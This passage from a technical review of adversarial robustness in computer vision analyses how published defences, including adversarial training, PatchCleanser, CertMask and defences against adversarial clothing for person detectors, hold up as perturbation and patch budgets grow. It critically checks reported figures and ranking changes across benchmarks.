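None of these networks fails suddenly at 8/255. The one trained on ten-step PGD loses between 3.3 and 4.3 percentage points of accuracy for each 1/255 increase in the limit across the whole range, and still labels 17% of images correctly at more than twice its training limit. Tests spaced 4/255 apart would show a sudden drop at 8/255, but could miss a small change in the rate of loss there. AutoAttack would probably give lower accuracy throughout.

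Some defences have no training limit. *PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) protects vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, without retraining them. A language model rewords the user's question in several ways, then splits each version into simple questions about single facts, such as whether an object is present. The vision-language model answers these, and the defence combines the answers, for instance by majority vote. Xu and colleagues report consistent gains on question answering, classification and captioning against attacks aimed at the original question.

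A simple calculation suggests that voting helps most at small limits. If a model answers five versions of a yes-or-no question about an attacked picture, and each answer has an independent 70% chance of being right, the majority is right 84% of the time. If a larger limit cuts that chance to 40%, the majority is right only 32% of the time, less often than a single answer. Real answers aren't independent, because they all depend on the same attacked picture, so the gain and the loss from voting are probably both smaller in practice.

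### What it costs to train for a larger limit

A designer who expects larger perturbations can train for them. Teymourian and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 with four one-step methods. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under ten-step PGD.

| Training limit | N-FGSM | SORA | MultiGrad | ATAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 87.4% / 66.4% | 87.9% / 66.9% | 87.6% / 66.5% | 90.6% / 61.5% |
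| 8/255 | 79.1% / 48.7% | 79.9% / 48.6% | 80.6% / 43.3% | 87.3% / 41.9% |
| 12/255 | 69.4% / 37.5% | 72.2% / 37.3% | 73.5% / 36.7% | 86.9% / 12.1% |
| 16/255 | 61.2% / 29.2% | 67.7% / 27.1% | 74.9% / 0.0% | 83.9% / 8.9% |

The caption doesn't state the test limit, but the figures make sense only if each network was tested against PGD at its own training limit. In the earlier sweep, N-FGSM trained at 8/255 scored 61.4% at 5/255 and 44.3% at 9/255. Linear interpolation gives 48.6% at 8/255, almost exactly the figure in this table. MultiGrad, however, scores 43.3% at 8/255 in this table and 43.6% at 9/255 in the sweep, so the two results can't come from the same network under the same attack.

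N-FGSM adds random noise of up to twice the limit to each training image, then takes one gradient step the size of the limit. Its clean accuracy falls by eight to ten points with each 4/255 increase in the limit. Its robust accuracy also falls, from 66.4% to 29.2%, because the attack grows with the training limit, so these robust figures don't show what training at a larger limit achieves. A fairer comparison would test the network trained at 8/255 and the one trained at the larger limit against the same attack.

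| Test limit | N-FGSM trained at 8/255 (estimated) | N-FGSM trained at the test limit | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 65.2% | 66.4% | +8.4 points |
| 12/255 | 32.0% | 37.5% | −9.7 points |
| 16/255 | 17.6% | 29.2% | −17.9 points |

The estimates again come from linear interpolation between the measured points. Training at 16/255 instead of 8/255 raises accuracy by nearly 12 points under attacks at 16/255 and lowers it by nearly 18 on clean images. According to Gilmer and colleagues' formula, this change reduces total errors only if attackers supply more than about 61% of the inputs. At 12/255 the threshold is about 64%. Both figures assume that every attacker uses the full limit.

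The network trained at 4/255 is more accurate than the one trained at 8/255, both on clean images and on images attacked at 4/255. Designers who expect attacks of only 4/255 therefore lose more than eight points of clean accuracy if they train at 8/255.

That result bears on a recommendation by Liu and colleagues, who argue that robustness at a limit ε on new images generally requires training at a slightly larger limit, ε + σ. Their theorem states that the average loss under attack on new images is no greater than the training loss of SR-WDRO at ε + σ, except with a probability of at most

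e^(−γn) · (4/δ)^m

Here n is the number of training images, and γ sets how far the method may reweight them. The radius δ is proportional to σ when the distance is measured as in SR-WDRO, and m is the number of balls of radius δ needed to cover every possible image. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and the default γ of 0.1, this probability falls below 1 only if m is less than about 900, even for a σ as large as 8/255, and natural photographs are far too varied to be covered by so few balls.

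The theorem also gives only a sufficient condition, so it doesn't show that training at ε itself would fail. The N-FGSM figures don't refute the advice either, since 8/255 is twice 4/255, not slightly larger. A direct test would be to train networks at 4/255, 5/255 and 6/255 and attack them all at 4/255.

### Why fast training methods collapse

MultiGrad's robust accuracy drops from 36.7% to zero between 12/255 and 16/255, while its clean accuracy rises slightly, so monitoring clean accuracy alone would not reveal the failure. ATAS averages 12.1% robust accuracy at 12/255 with a standard deviation of 9.6 points, which suggests that some of its training runs collapsed and others did not.

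One-step methods save time because they compute the gradient once per attack, whereas ten-step PGD computes it ten times. They then have to assume that the gradient remains a good guide over the whole step. Teymourian and colleagues analyse what happens when the loss surface curves. If an attack moves every pixel value by α in the direction of the gradient's sign, then

rise in loss ≈ α‖g‖₁ − ½cα²

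where g is the gradient and c measures how strongly the surface bends downwards along the step. The first term is the familiar linear estimate, and the second corrects it for curvature, which matters more as the step grows. The loss rises most at a step of α* = ‖g‖₁/c.

Suppose that α* is 8/255 for some network. A step of 4/255 then achieves 75% of the greatest possible rise in the loss, and a step of 16/255 leaves the loss unchanged. A longer step lowers the loss, so the "attacked" image is easier to classify than the original, and training on such images does not make the network resistant to attacks.

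Training can also create this curvature. If every training attack moves each pixel value by the same fixed amount, the network can learn to lower the loss at the end of that step while leaving it high along the way. PGD takes shorter steps and finds the errors in between. Researchers call this training failure catastrophic overfitting, and it caused the 0.08% accuracy of the fine-tuned ResNet-50 mentioned earlier.

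Teymourian and colleagues trained a network with the plain fast gradient sign method at 8/255. Against the same one-step attack, it scored 38.2% at 3/255, 91.3% at 5/255 and 58.1% at 9/255. Against PGD, it scored below 0.2% at every limit tested. The rise between 3/255 and 5/255 shows that the one-step attack is failing.

Fast methods are designed to prevent this in different ways. N-FGSM adds noise that varies where each attack starts and ends. MultiGrad computes gradients from three random starting points and changes a pixel value only if all three point in the same direction for it. ATAS takes shorter steps on images with larger gradients. Shorter steps make the training attacks weaker, which may explain its high clean accuracy and weak robustness.

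SORA estimates the best step length from the curvature. It compares the gradient at the start of the step with the gradient at the end, which training already computes to update the network. If the two differ a lot, SORA shortens the next step. For each pixel value, it draws a random length up to the estimated one. In one training run with the plain one-step method, the two gradients began to diverge about 50 batches before the network's accuracy under PGD visibly separated from its accuracy under the one-step attack. Someone monitoring the gradients could therefore have intervened before the collapse.

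The limit at which a method collapses depends on the data. On CIFAR-10, N-FGSM avoids collapse at limits up to 16/255. On PathMNIST, a set of microscope images of bowel tissue, its accuracy under AutoAttack was only 1.9% at 8/255, compared with 35.5% for SORA. The same N-FGSM network scored 18.8% against ten-step PGD, which made the failure look much less severe. The CIFAR-10 results at 12/255 and 16/255 also rely on ten-step PGD, so they may also overstate robustness.

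### Early evidence that the order changes

In 2020, Risse and colleagues compared five small networks on CIFAR-10, four of them trained for robustness. The table shows their reported error rates under PGD converted to robust accuracy.

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, no defence | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| KW (training on a provable bound on the loss) | 57% | 43% | 27% |
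| MMR + AT (adversarial training with a penalty for small margins) | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| MMR-UNIV (a margin penalty for several norms) | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training leads KW by 5 points at 1/255 but trails it by 11 at 4/255 and by 19 at 8/255. With 10,000 test images, these differences are far too large to be due to chance. The change in order at the bottom of the table is much less convincing, because adversarial training falls behind MMR-UNIV by only one point at 8/255.

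These networks have only two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, and the best has 27% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 73.7% for the strongest model on RobustBench. The table is therefore good evidence that large reversals occur, but weak evidence of how often they occur among modern defences.

The newer sweep by Teymourian and colleagues also contains reversals, mostly below the training limit. With the collapsed network excluded, ATAS ranks first of eleven methods at 3/255 and last at 5/255, while TRADES ranks tenth at 3/255 and first at 13/255 and 17/255. The change in order at 5/255 means little, because only 2.3 points separate the eleven methods there. From 9/255 upwards the order barely changes, and the gap between first and last reaches 16 points at 13/255.

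Clean accuracy probably explains part of this. ATAS scores 87.3% on clean images and N-FGSM 79.1%, so ATAS is more accurate at very small limits, but its accuracy then falls faster.

### Thirty models under AutoAttack

In the largest recent comparison, Scionis and colleagues used AutoAttack to rank 20 CIFAR-10 models at ten distance limits per norm, with 1,000 images for each model. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 moved by at least five places. They also ranked ten ImageNet models, all of which moved by at least two places under ℓ∞.

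Their clearest example involves two CIFAR-10 models, labelled C19 and C9. Wang and colleagues trained C19 against ℓ∞ attacks, while Maini and colleagues trained C9 against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at the reference budget for each norm.

| Attack | C19 | C9 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 | 67.8% | 35.5% |
| ℓ2 limit of 0.5 | 71.1% | 58.9% |
| ℓ1 limit of 12 | 11.3% | 41.3% |

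At the ℓ2 reference budget, C19 leads C9 by 12.2 points, or 122 images out of 1,000. At larger limits, the curves cross and C9 leads. The area under the whole ℓ2 curve is slightly larger for C9, because its advantage at large limits outweighs its deficit at small ones. A leaderboard at 0.5 would rank C19 fourth and C9 sixteenth, and would not show the reversal.

The ℓ1 results suggest a possible reason. C19 is weak against large changes to a few values. An ℓ2 limit also allows such changes, and increasingly so as the limit grows. C9 was trained on such attacks. Scionis and colleagues did not test this explanation.

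Their ℓ∞ example comes from ImageNet. At 4/255, a model by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues (I3) scores 53.9% and one by Chen and colleagues (I1) scores 45.2%, but I1 overtakes I3 at larger limits. Scionis and colleagues say this is the only ℓ∞ crossing they observed beyond the reference budget. One crossing cannot move ten models by two places each, so the other changes in rank must come from limits below 4/255 or from crossings they did not count.

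Judging by their figures, they seem to have missed or disregarded some reversals. Two models by Singh and colleagues, I9 and I10, trail I3 by 0.1 and 0.9 points at 4/255, yet the areas under their curves are considerably larger. If all the extra area came from limits below 4/255, each model would have to lead I3 by an average of roughly four points or more over those limits. I9 and I10 more likely overtake I3 at larger limits, so the ℓ∞ order beyond the reference budget may be less stable than a single crossing implies.

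### How much the rank changes matter

A score of 60% on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Testing two models on the same images reduces the uncertainty in the gap between their scores, because an unusually hard sample lowers both. If exactly one model is right on 100 of the images, the standard error of the gap is about one point. C19's lead of 12.2 points at the reference budget is clearly real, but a gap of one or two points could easily disappear on a new sample.

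Many of the CIFAR-10 models have similar scores. At an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, five of them score between 64.2% and 65.8%. The lowest of these ranks thirteenth overall, and would rise five places if it gained just over three points on its neighbours. A move of five places can therefore reflect a modest change or a large one, so a count of how many models move is hard to interpret without the gaps between their scores.

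The choice of attack also makes measured robustness uncertain. On ImageNet at the ℓ2 reference budget of 3.0, AutoAttack reduced I3's accuracy to 20.3%, while Scionis and colleagues' ensemble reduced it to 15.5%. This difference of nearly five points between two strong attacks is larger than many of the gaps that determine how defences rank.

Differences in robust accuracy matter least near zero. Seven CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ∞ attacks score between 8.5% and 11.3% at an ℓ1 limit of 12. The lowest-scoring model would rank first if it resisted attacks on 29 more images out of 1,000, but it would still fail on nearly nine in ten. For ℓ1 attacks of that size, a model such as C8 is a better choice than any of the seven. Jiang and colleagues trained C8 against ℓ1 attacks, and it scores 52.0%.

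The mix of models also inflates the changes in ranking under ℓ2. Most of the 20 CIFAR-10 models were trained against attacks in another norm, and RobustBench would normally rank those on a different leaderboard. The four trained against ℓ2 attacks score 77.1%, 73.4%, 73.3% and 70.3% at the reference budget. Ranking these four by the area under their curves only swaps second and third place, which were one image apart at the reference budget. A leaderboard restricted to models trained for its own norm may be considerably more stable than the count of 17 out of 20 suggests, though four models are too few to be sure.

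## How patch defences fare as the patch grows

Defences with proven guarantees weaken gradually as the patch grows. PatchCleanser certifies 62% of ImageNet images against a patch covering 2% of the picture, 46% at 8%, and 21% at 25%. A much smaller increase in patch size can remove all the benefit of a defence without such a guarantee. In a test on a person detector, feature clipping helped considerably at the usual patch size but not at all once the patch's side was 1.5 times as long.

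### How double masking works

PatchCleanser doesn't require the defender to know where the patch is. The defender prepares a grid of square masks, six across and six down, so that any patch up to a chosen size lies entirely inside at least one of them. The defence then takes up to three steps.

1. It lays each of the 36 masks over the image in turn and classifies the results. If all 36 labels agree, it returns that label.
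2. If they disagree, it looks at each mask that produced something other than the most common label. It keeps that mask in place, adds each of the 36 masks in turn as a second one, and classifies again. If every result matches the dissenting label, it returns that label.
3. If no dissenting label passes this test, it returns the most common label from the first step.

Suppose a patch on a photograph of a bus makes the classifier label it "ostrich". In the first round, 33 masks give "ostrich", two give "truck" and one gives "bus". Only the "bus" mask hides the whole patch. Each "truck" mask leaves part of the patch visible, but one of its second-round images also has the "bus" mask, which hides the rest. The classifier labels that image "bus", so the labels disagree and the defence discards "truck". The 36 second-round images that start with the "bus" mask show none of the patch. All of them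 give "bus", so the defence returns that label.

The proof requires the classifier to label the clean photograph correctly under every pair of masks. There are 666 combinations to check, 630 with two different masks and 36 with the same mask twice. Xiang and colleagues prove that if the classifier gets all of them right, no patch of the permitted size can change the output, because none of the three steps can return a wrong label.

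- The first step can't, because at least one mask hides the patch and gives the correct label, so the labels can't all agree on a wrong one.
- The second step can't, because one of the second masks hides the patch. What remains is the clean image under two masks, which the classifier gets right, and this breaks any agreement on a wrong label.
- The third step can't, because if the most common label were wrong, the mask that hides the patch would be a dissenter, and it would already have passed the second step.

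The check needs only the clean image and its true label, with no attack. An image that passes all 666 checks is safe, but one that fails a check may still be safe. On 1,000 ImageNet images, Xiang and colleagues certified 63.6%. Accuracy was 77.2% under an attack with 100 steps and one patch position, and 69.9% with 200 steps and ten positions. They optimised these patches against the undefended model, so an attack designed for the masking might bring accuracy closer to the certified figure.

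The defence is slow, taking an average of 672 milliseconds per image compared with 17 for the same network without it, even though a clean image usually needs only the first 36 classifications. *PATCHCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that many certified patch defences multiply the computation by 10 to 100.

### From patch size to mask size

A larger patch needs larger covering masks. For an image n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k mask positions per axis, the rule in PatchCleanser is

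s = ⌈(n − p + 1) / k⌉ and m = p + s − 1

where s is the distance between neighbouring positions, m is the width of the mask, and the brackets mean rounding up. Neighbouring masks then overlap by p − 1 pixels. A patch that starts one pixel too late to fit inside one mask therefore fits inside the next.

For a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image with six mask positions, the distance between positions is (224 − 32 + 1) / 6, or 32.2, which rounds up to 33 pixels. The mask is 32 + 33 − 1 = 64 pixels wide and hides 8% of the image. For a 64-pixel patch, the distance is 27 pixels and the mask is 90 pixels wide, hiding 16%. The table applies the rule to each patch size for which Xiang and colleagues report certified accuracy on ImageNet. Their classifier was a vision transformer, which splits an image into small blocks and compares them with each other.

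| Patch side | Share of the image | Mask side | Hidden by one mask | Most that two masks hide | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1% | 55 | 6% | 12% | 66.4% |
| 32 | 2% | 64 | 8% | 16% | 62.1% |
| 39 | 3% | 69 | 9% | 19% | 59.0% |
| 64 | 8% | 90 | 16% | 32% | 46.1% |
| 112 | 25% | 130 | 34% | 65% | 20.5% |

The usual sizes of 1%, 2% and 3% cover only a small part of this range. With six positions per axis, the mask's width is roughly 37 pixels plus five-sixths of the patch's width, so even a one-pixel patch needs a 38-pixel mask. Tripling the patch's area from 1% to 3% widens the mask by only 14 pixels and lowers certified accuracy by 7 points. Anyone who saw only these three results would underestimate the effect of larger patches.

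At 112 pixels, the masks are also wider than half the image, so every one hides the centre, where the main object usually is. Even so, the classifier passes all 666 checks on a fifth of the images. Clean accuracy also stays above 80% at this size, because on most clean images the defence needs only the 36 single masks to agree. At 192 pixels, where each mask hides 77% of the picture, clean accuracy falls to 0.1%, the level of random guessing among 1,000 classes.

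More mask positions allow smaller masks. With a mask at every possible position, 32-pixel masks would be enough for a 32-pixel patch, but there would be 37,249 masks and nearly 700 million pairs to check. With only two positions per axis, the same 32-pixel patch needs 128-pixel masks. Certified accuracy then drops from 62.2% to 44.3% on a sample of 5,000 images, but the time per image falls from 672 to 79 milliseconds.

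Those 128-pixel masks are almost as large as the 130-pixel masks in the last row of the table, yet they certify more than twice as many images. There are only four of them, each in a corner, which leaves ten combinations to check. The set of 36 130-pixel masks includes some over the middle of the image. The loss of certified accuracy therefore depends on the number and position of the masks as well as their size.

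### When the defender misjudges the patch

The certificate depends only on the masks. A defender who prepares for a 64-pixel patch uses 90-pixel masks and certifies 46.1% of images, whether the actual patch measures 64 pixels or 32. If it measures 32, the defender has overestimated its area fourfold and lost 16 points of certified accuracy. Clean accuracy barely changes, so the defender wouldn't notice the loss in everyday use. Even so, PatchCleanser certifies far more images than the 26.0% that the best earlier defence certified with the correct patch size.

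The proof is invalid if the patch is larger than the defence assumes. The masks for a 32-pixel patch start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160 along each axis. A 33-pixel patch that starts at pixel 32 extends one pixel past the right edge of the first mask and one pixel past the left edge of the second. No single mask fully covers a patch of this size at about 4% of its possible positions, and an attacker who knows where the masks are can choose one of those positions. A 64-pixel patch fits inside a mask at only 36 of its 25,921 possible positions.

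An attack may still fail when the proof no longer holds. At the positions where no mask fully covers a 33-pixel patch, the best mask may leave only a strip one pixel wide visible, which could be harmless. A 64-pixel patch placed midway between masks leaves much more of itself visible. Since the certificate no longer applies, only an adaptive attack can show how much protection is left.

The estimate has to cover the patch's shape as well as its size. Xiang and colleagues considered an attacker who may use any rectangle covering up to 1% of the image, from a nearly square block to a thin strip across the whole picture. Six mask shapes cover all of these rectangles. They also tested two separate squares of 1% each. The results come from 500 ImageNet images.

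| What the attacker may paint | Total area | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One square | 1% | 68.2% |
| Any one rectangle | 1% | 49.8% |
| One square | 2% | 63.2% |
| Two squares | 2% | 45.8% |

Letting the attacker choose the patch's shape lowers the defence's score by 18 points at the same area, while doubling the area of a square patch lowers it by 5. A statement that a defence is certified for "1% patches" is therefore incomplete unless it also says which shapes are covered. A real attacker isn't limited to squares, so the figures for one square probably overstate the protection in many practical settings.

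### How earlier certified defences compare

Most earlier certified defences limit what each part of the network can see. The network computes features, each of which depends on a small window of the image, called its receptive field. A patch can corrupt only the features whose windows it touches, and the defence combines all the features in a way that limits the influence of a few bad ones, for example by majority vote. The number of features a patch can corrupt along each axis is

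⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

where p is again the patch's side, r is the width of the window and s is now the distance between neighbouring windows. With 17-pixel windows placed 8 pixels apart, a 224-pixel image has 26 features per axis. A 32-pixel patch can corrupt a block of 6 by 6, or 5% of all the features. A 64-pixel patch can corrupt 15% and a 112-pixel patch 38%.

The next table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet at the three customary sizes.

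| Defence | 1% | 2% | 3% | Share of the 1% result kept at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | 66.4% | 62.1% | 59.0% | 89% |
| PatchGuard | 32.3% | 26.0% | 19.7% | 61% |
| BagCert | 27.8% | 22.7% | 18.0% | 65% |
| De-randomized Smoothing | 17.7% | 14.0% | 11.2% | 63% |
| Clipped BagNet | 13.4% | 7.1% | 3.1% | 23% |

Unlike the distance-limit results, these show no change of order, so a benchmark that used any one of the customary patch sizes would have ranked the defences identically. The same is true of Xiang and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. However, PatchGuard's lead over BagCert shrinks from 4.5 points to 1.7 as the patch grows, so the two might swap places at a slightly larger size. De-randomized Smoothing and Clipped BagNet certify nothing by the time the patch is 96 pixels wide.

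### CertMask's two sweeps

In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2026) try to avoid the second round of masking. They place the masks so that, for any possible patch, at least six masks each hide it completely, and they classify the image once under each mask. If all the labels agree, the defence returns that label. If they disagree, it returns the label that occurs exactly six times, or the most common label if none does.

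In the first sweep in *CertMask*, a vision transformer's certified accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76% to 62% as the covering masks grew from 40 to 120 pixels, while its clean accuracy stayed fairly stable. The paper doesn't give the patch size, but it must have been under 40 pixels, since a mask has to contain the patch. The sweep therefore measures how much certified accuracy falls as the masks hide more of the picture, from 3% of it to 29%. The extended version of *CertMask* (2025) adds figures for a ResNet, a convolutional network, whose certified accuracy fell from 68.5% with 56-pixel masks to 61.4% with 88-pixel masks and 54.3% with 120-pixel masks, about 7 points for every 32 pixels.

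The second sweep enlarges the patch from 30 to 130 pixels and compares CertMask with PatchCleanser. At the largest size, CertMask still certifies about 66.8% of images, while PatchCleanser certifies almost none. Lyu and colleagues don't say whether they enlarged PatchCleanser's masks to match. Their explanation, that larger patches are more likely to escape its "randomized coverage", suggests that they may not have. But PatchCleanser's masks sit on a fixed grid, and no patch can escape them if the defender follows the sizing rule. Xiang and colleagues, who did enlarge the masks, still certified 20.5% of images with a 112-pixel patch.

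CertMask's result in the second sweep is hard to reconcile with the first, where certified accuracy fell to 62% with 120-pixel masks. A 130-pixel patch needs masks larger than 130 pixels, which should lower accuracy further, but certified accuracy in the second sweep is 66.8%. CertMask's masks may also have stayed the same size as the patch grew, in which case the result isn't a certificate for the larger patch.

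The voting rule is open to a more basic doubt, because the paper's four theorems establish where the masks must go and how many a defender needs, but not that the vote picks the right label. An attack can succeed even when the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every mask. In the bus example, the six masks that hide the patch completely give "bus". A seventh might hide all but a sliver of the patch and also give "bus", while the rest give "ostrich". "Bus" then occurs seven times instead of exactly six, so the defence falls back on the most common label and returns "ostrich".

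PatchCleanser uses a second round of masks to resolve disagreements among the first-round predictions. An older defence called Minority Reports uses only one round, and it detects attacks without recovering the correct label. With PatchCleanser's masks, it certified 74.3% of ImageNet images against a 2% patch. CertMask's 75.5% at the same patch size is close to that and well above PatchCleanser's 62.1%. CertMask's figures may therefore measure how often a classifier is right under every mask applied on its own, which is enough to detect an attack but not to correct for it.

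CertMask's speed advantage is also doubtful at this setting. Lyu and colleagues emphasise that its computation grows linearly with the number of masks, not quadratically. But for a 2% patch they use 48-pixel masks, and their formula then requires 1,176 of them. PatchCleanser needs only 36 masks and at most 666 classifications per image.

### Images with several objects

*PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) extends PatchCleanser to images with several kinds of object, such as a street scene with a person, a bicycle and a dog. It treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and certifies each answer in turn. For the worst case, it counts every answer it can't certify as wrong, either as a missed object if the object is present or as a false report if it is absent.

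These counts give a guaranteed minimum for recall (the share of real objects found) and for precision (the share of reported objects that are real). The results below use average precision, which summarises precision over a range of recall levels. The test images come from MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object.

| Patch size | Average precision on clean images | Certified average precision | Certified precision at 25% recall |
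|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 85.7% | 51.2% | 97.8% |
| 2% | 83.8% | 38.0% | 91.7% |
| 8% | 80.1% | 19.7% | 50.3% |
| 32% | 70.0% | 6.2% | 9.2% |

Certified average precision roughly halves between patch sizes of 2% and 8% and is close to zero at 32%. In the last column, which covers the quarter of objects that are easiest to certify, precision hardly falls between 0.5% and 2%, then drops by more than 40 points at each of the next two sizes. A defender who only needs to find a few prominent objects can therefore tolerate a patch of 2% but not one of 8%.

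The fall is much steeper than in ordinary classification. PatchCleanser kept about three-quarters of its ImageNet certificates when the patch grew from 2% to 8% of the image, while certified average precision on MS-COCO fell by about half. These are different measures. Jacob and colleagues suggest that the steeper fall is likely because many objects in MS-COCO are small, so one mask can hide them completely. Xiang and colleagues likewise found that larger objects in ImageNet were generally easier to certify.

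The certified figures in the table use a refinement that applies when the attacker has only one patch. Suppose a patch in the bottom left corner could hide both the dog and the bicycle, while only a patch near the top could hide the person. Certifying each class separately would count all three as missed. But a single patch can't be in both places, so at least one object is always detected and the guaranteed recall is one-third. In the main test, with a 2% patch, this refinement raised certified average precision from 41.8% to 44.9%. Both scores are higher than the 38.0% in the table because Jacob and colleagues had trained the network in that test on partly masked images.

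### Training on masked images

Saxena and colleagues (2026) found that when the classifier had only ordinary training, PatchCleanser certified just 4.8% of German traffic signs with a ResNet-50 and 1.7% with a smaller network. A sign's meaning usually depends on a small symbol in the middle, such as the digits of a speed limit. With the smaller network, a mask at the border produced an error rate of about 3%, while each of the four central masks produced one of 50–59%. None of the 651 speed-limit signs could be certified, because 30, 50 and 80 look the same once a mask hides the digits.

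They then trained the classifiers on images covered by random pairs of the defence's own masks. Half the time, they drew the first mask from the central sixteen positions. Certified accuracy rose to 60.0% for the ResNet-50 and 53.5% for the smaller network. With the defence running, the ResNet-50's accuracy on clean images fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. The proof still holds after this training because it applies to any classifier that passes the checks.

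The improvement is large, but the baseline is weaker than its name suggests. Saxena and colleagues use "the original PatchCleanser" to mean the version without training on masked images, but Xiang and colleagues trained their classifiers by default on images with two large squares blanked out at random. On photographs of house numbers, where a mask can also hide the digit, that training raised a ResNet's certified accuracy from 0.9% to 65.3%. A comparison with this simpler method would show whether training on the defence's exact masks helps further.

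The traffic-sign study covers only one patch size, 2.4% of the image. For the ResNet-50, that means a 20-pixel patch and 38-pixel masks on a 128-pixel image. A patch twice as wide would need 54-pixel masks, which hide 18% of the sign instead of 9%. A classifier trained on the smaller masks might cope poorly with the larger ones, just as a network trained at 8/255 loses accuracy at 12/255. The defender could retrain with larger masks, but those masks would still have to leave the digits visible. The study also used only 2,000 test images and trained each network once.

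### Feature clipping against a larger patch

Defences without a proof often have no setting for patch size. One example is feature clipping, which caps unusually strong signals inside the network. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the protection from feature clipping still depends on patch size. They placed patches on people in photographs and measured the average precision with which Faster R-CNN, an object detector, detected the people.

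The usual patch has a side equal to 0.2 times the diagonal of the box around the person. At this size, the undefended detector's average precision fell to 37.3%. With feature clipping, it stayed above 53% against every patch tested, including adaptive patches, which are optimised against the clipping itself. As the patch was enlarged in stages to 1.5 times the usual side length, or 2.25 times the area, average precision against the adaptive patches fell quickly. At the largest size, when each detector faced a patch designed for it, the defended detector did no better than the undefended one.

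Larger patches hide more of the person, but this is probably not the main reason they defeat the defence. The defended detector kept an average precision above 60% against patches of the same sizes that Zhang and colleagues had optimised for the undefended detector. Those patches hid just as much of the body, so the difference must come from the pattern. A non-adaptive test would therefore have missed the failure completely at any of these sizes.

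The experiment kept the patch design at 300 by 300 pixels for every patch size, so the attacker always had the same number of values to optimise. This makes it unlikely that the larger patches worked better only because their designs held more detail. But the design has to shrink to fit into the photograph. If the box around a person has a diagonal of 300 pixels, the usual patch is 60 pixels wide in the image and the enlarged one is 90. The detector then receives 8,100 attacked pixels instead of 3,600, and fine details that vanish in the smaller patch may survive in the larger one.

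### Clothes that beat nine defences

Zhang and colleagues turned to clothing as a natural way to cover more of a person, since holding up a board larger than one's body would look odd. They optimised a pattern on a three-dimensional model of a dressed person, seen from many angles against different backgrounds. They first tested the pattern on rendered images, comparing it with a random one.

| Faster R-CNN with | Random pattern | Optimised pattern |
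|---|---|---|
| No defence | 88.5% | 0.03% |
| Adversarial training | 93.7% | 6.0% |
| Feature clipping | 89.1% | 0.9% |

The figures are average precision, and the attacks on the two defended models were adaptive. Covering the body with a random pattern evidently does little harm, so a large area alone isn't enough to defeat the detector. The adversarially trained model had trained only against faint changes of up to 4/255, which makes its result less surprising.

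Zhang and colleagues then optimised one pattern against several defended detectors together and had it made into a shirt and trousers. A camera filmed two people turning in a circle in these clothes. The attack counted as successful in a frame if the detector drew no sufficiently accurate box around the person with a confidence above 0.5. The attack succeeded in 96.06% of frames against the undefended detector and in at least 64.84% against each of nine defences, including feature clipping, local gradient smoothing and several methods that look for a patch and remove it.

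The larger attacked area is only one possible reason the nine defences failed. Unlike an ordinary patch, the clothes also wrap around the body, have no square outline, and show a pattern from every side. A defence that learned to find square patches may miss a printed shirt of any size. Separating these causes would take further tests, such as printing the same kind of pattern on a small part of the shirt, or using a square patch as large as the shirt. The experiment with feature clipping comes closest to isolating area, because the patch stayed square, but it covers only one defence on one detector.

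Larger patches create a problem that better detection can't solve. Blacking out a small patch leaves most of the person visible, but blacking out adversarial clothes removes most of the person too. Some defences fill the gap with generated pixels, but these can't reliably restore a body that the clothes had covered. PatchCleanser has the same problem when its masks are large enough to hide the object.

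### A benchmark for detectors

In contrast, several of the nine defences performed well in the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues (2025), which combines 13 attacks with 11 detectors. The attacks were ordinary patches that the researchers had optimised against the undefended detectors. On Faster R-CNN, average precision was 46.4% without a defence, 80.6% with local gradient smoothing and 85.8% with NAPGuard, which uses a trained network to locate patches. The printed clothes nevertheless beat both defences in most video frames. The clothes differed from ordinary patches in pattern, shape and area, and the two studies used different measures, so the results don't show which difference mattered most. Still, a high score against ordinary patches is weak evidence of protection against larger attacks.

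Averages in this benchmark also hide large differences between attacks. The table shows three defences with almost equal average precision over all attacks and detectors, and one that did much worse.

| Defence | Mean | Lowest result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | – |
| NutNet | 76.5% | 55.8% |
| PAD | 76.1% | 41.0% |
| NAPGuard | 75.9% | 46.9% |
| Zmask | 56.7% | 6.4% |

An attacker would choose the patch that works best, so the lowest result is a better guide to security. By that measure, NutNet leads PAD by 15 points instead of 0.4. NAPGuard located patches most accurately but didn't protect the detectors best, so locating the patch is only part of the task.

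Zheng and colleagues also provide some evidence on texture, finding that patches resembling ordinary pictures, such as a dog or a cartoon, are harder to defend against than noisy ones. Researchers had commonly blamed this on the amount of fine detail in the patches, but Zheng and colleagues attribute it to the patches' overall appearance, which differs from that of the patches used to build the defences. Training existing defences on the team's more varied collection of patches improved average precision by a mean of 15 points. Patterned clothing of any size may be hard to defend against for the same reason.

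In their tests with printed patches, average precision rose from 60% at close range to 85% at 9 metres, even though distant people are usually harder to detect. The attack therefore weakened as the patch took up fewer pixels, although it still covered the same share of the body. A patch budget for detectors should state both the share of the object that the patch covers and the patch's width in pixels, because a patch that covers a fifth of someone's body may work at 3 metres and fail at 9.

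## When a robustness curve misleads

A weak attack produces a curve that lies above the true one, often by an amount that changes with the budget. If the attack uses a smaller share of its budget as the limit grows, the curve is too flat. If it works poorly with small masks, the defence looks better against small patches than it is. Some of these errors are visible in the curve, but others leave it smooth and plausible.

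### What the shape can reveal

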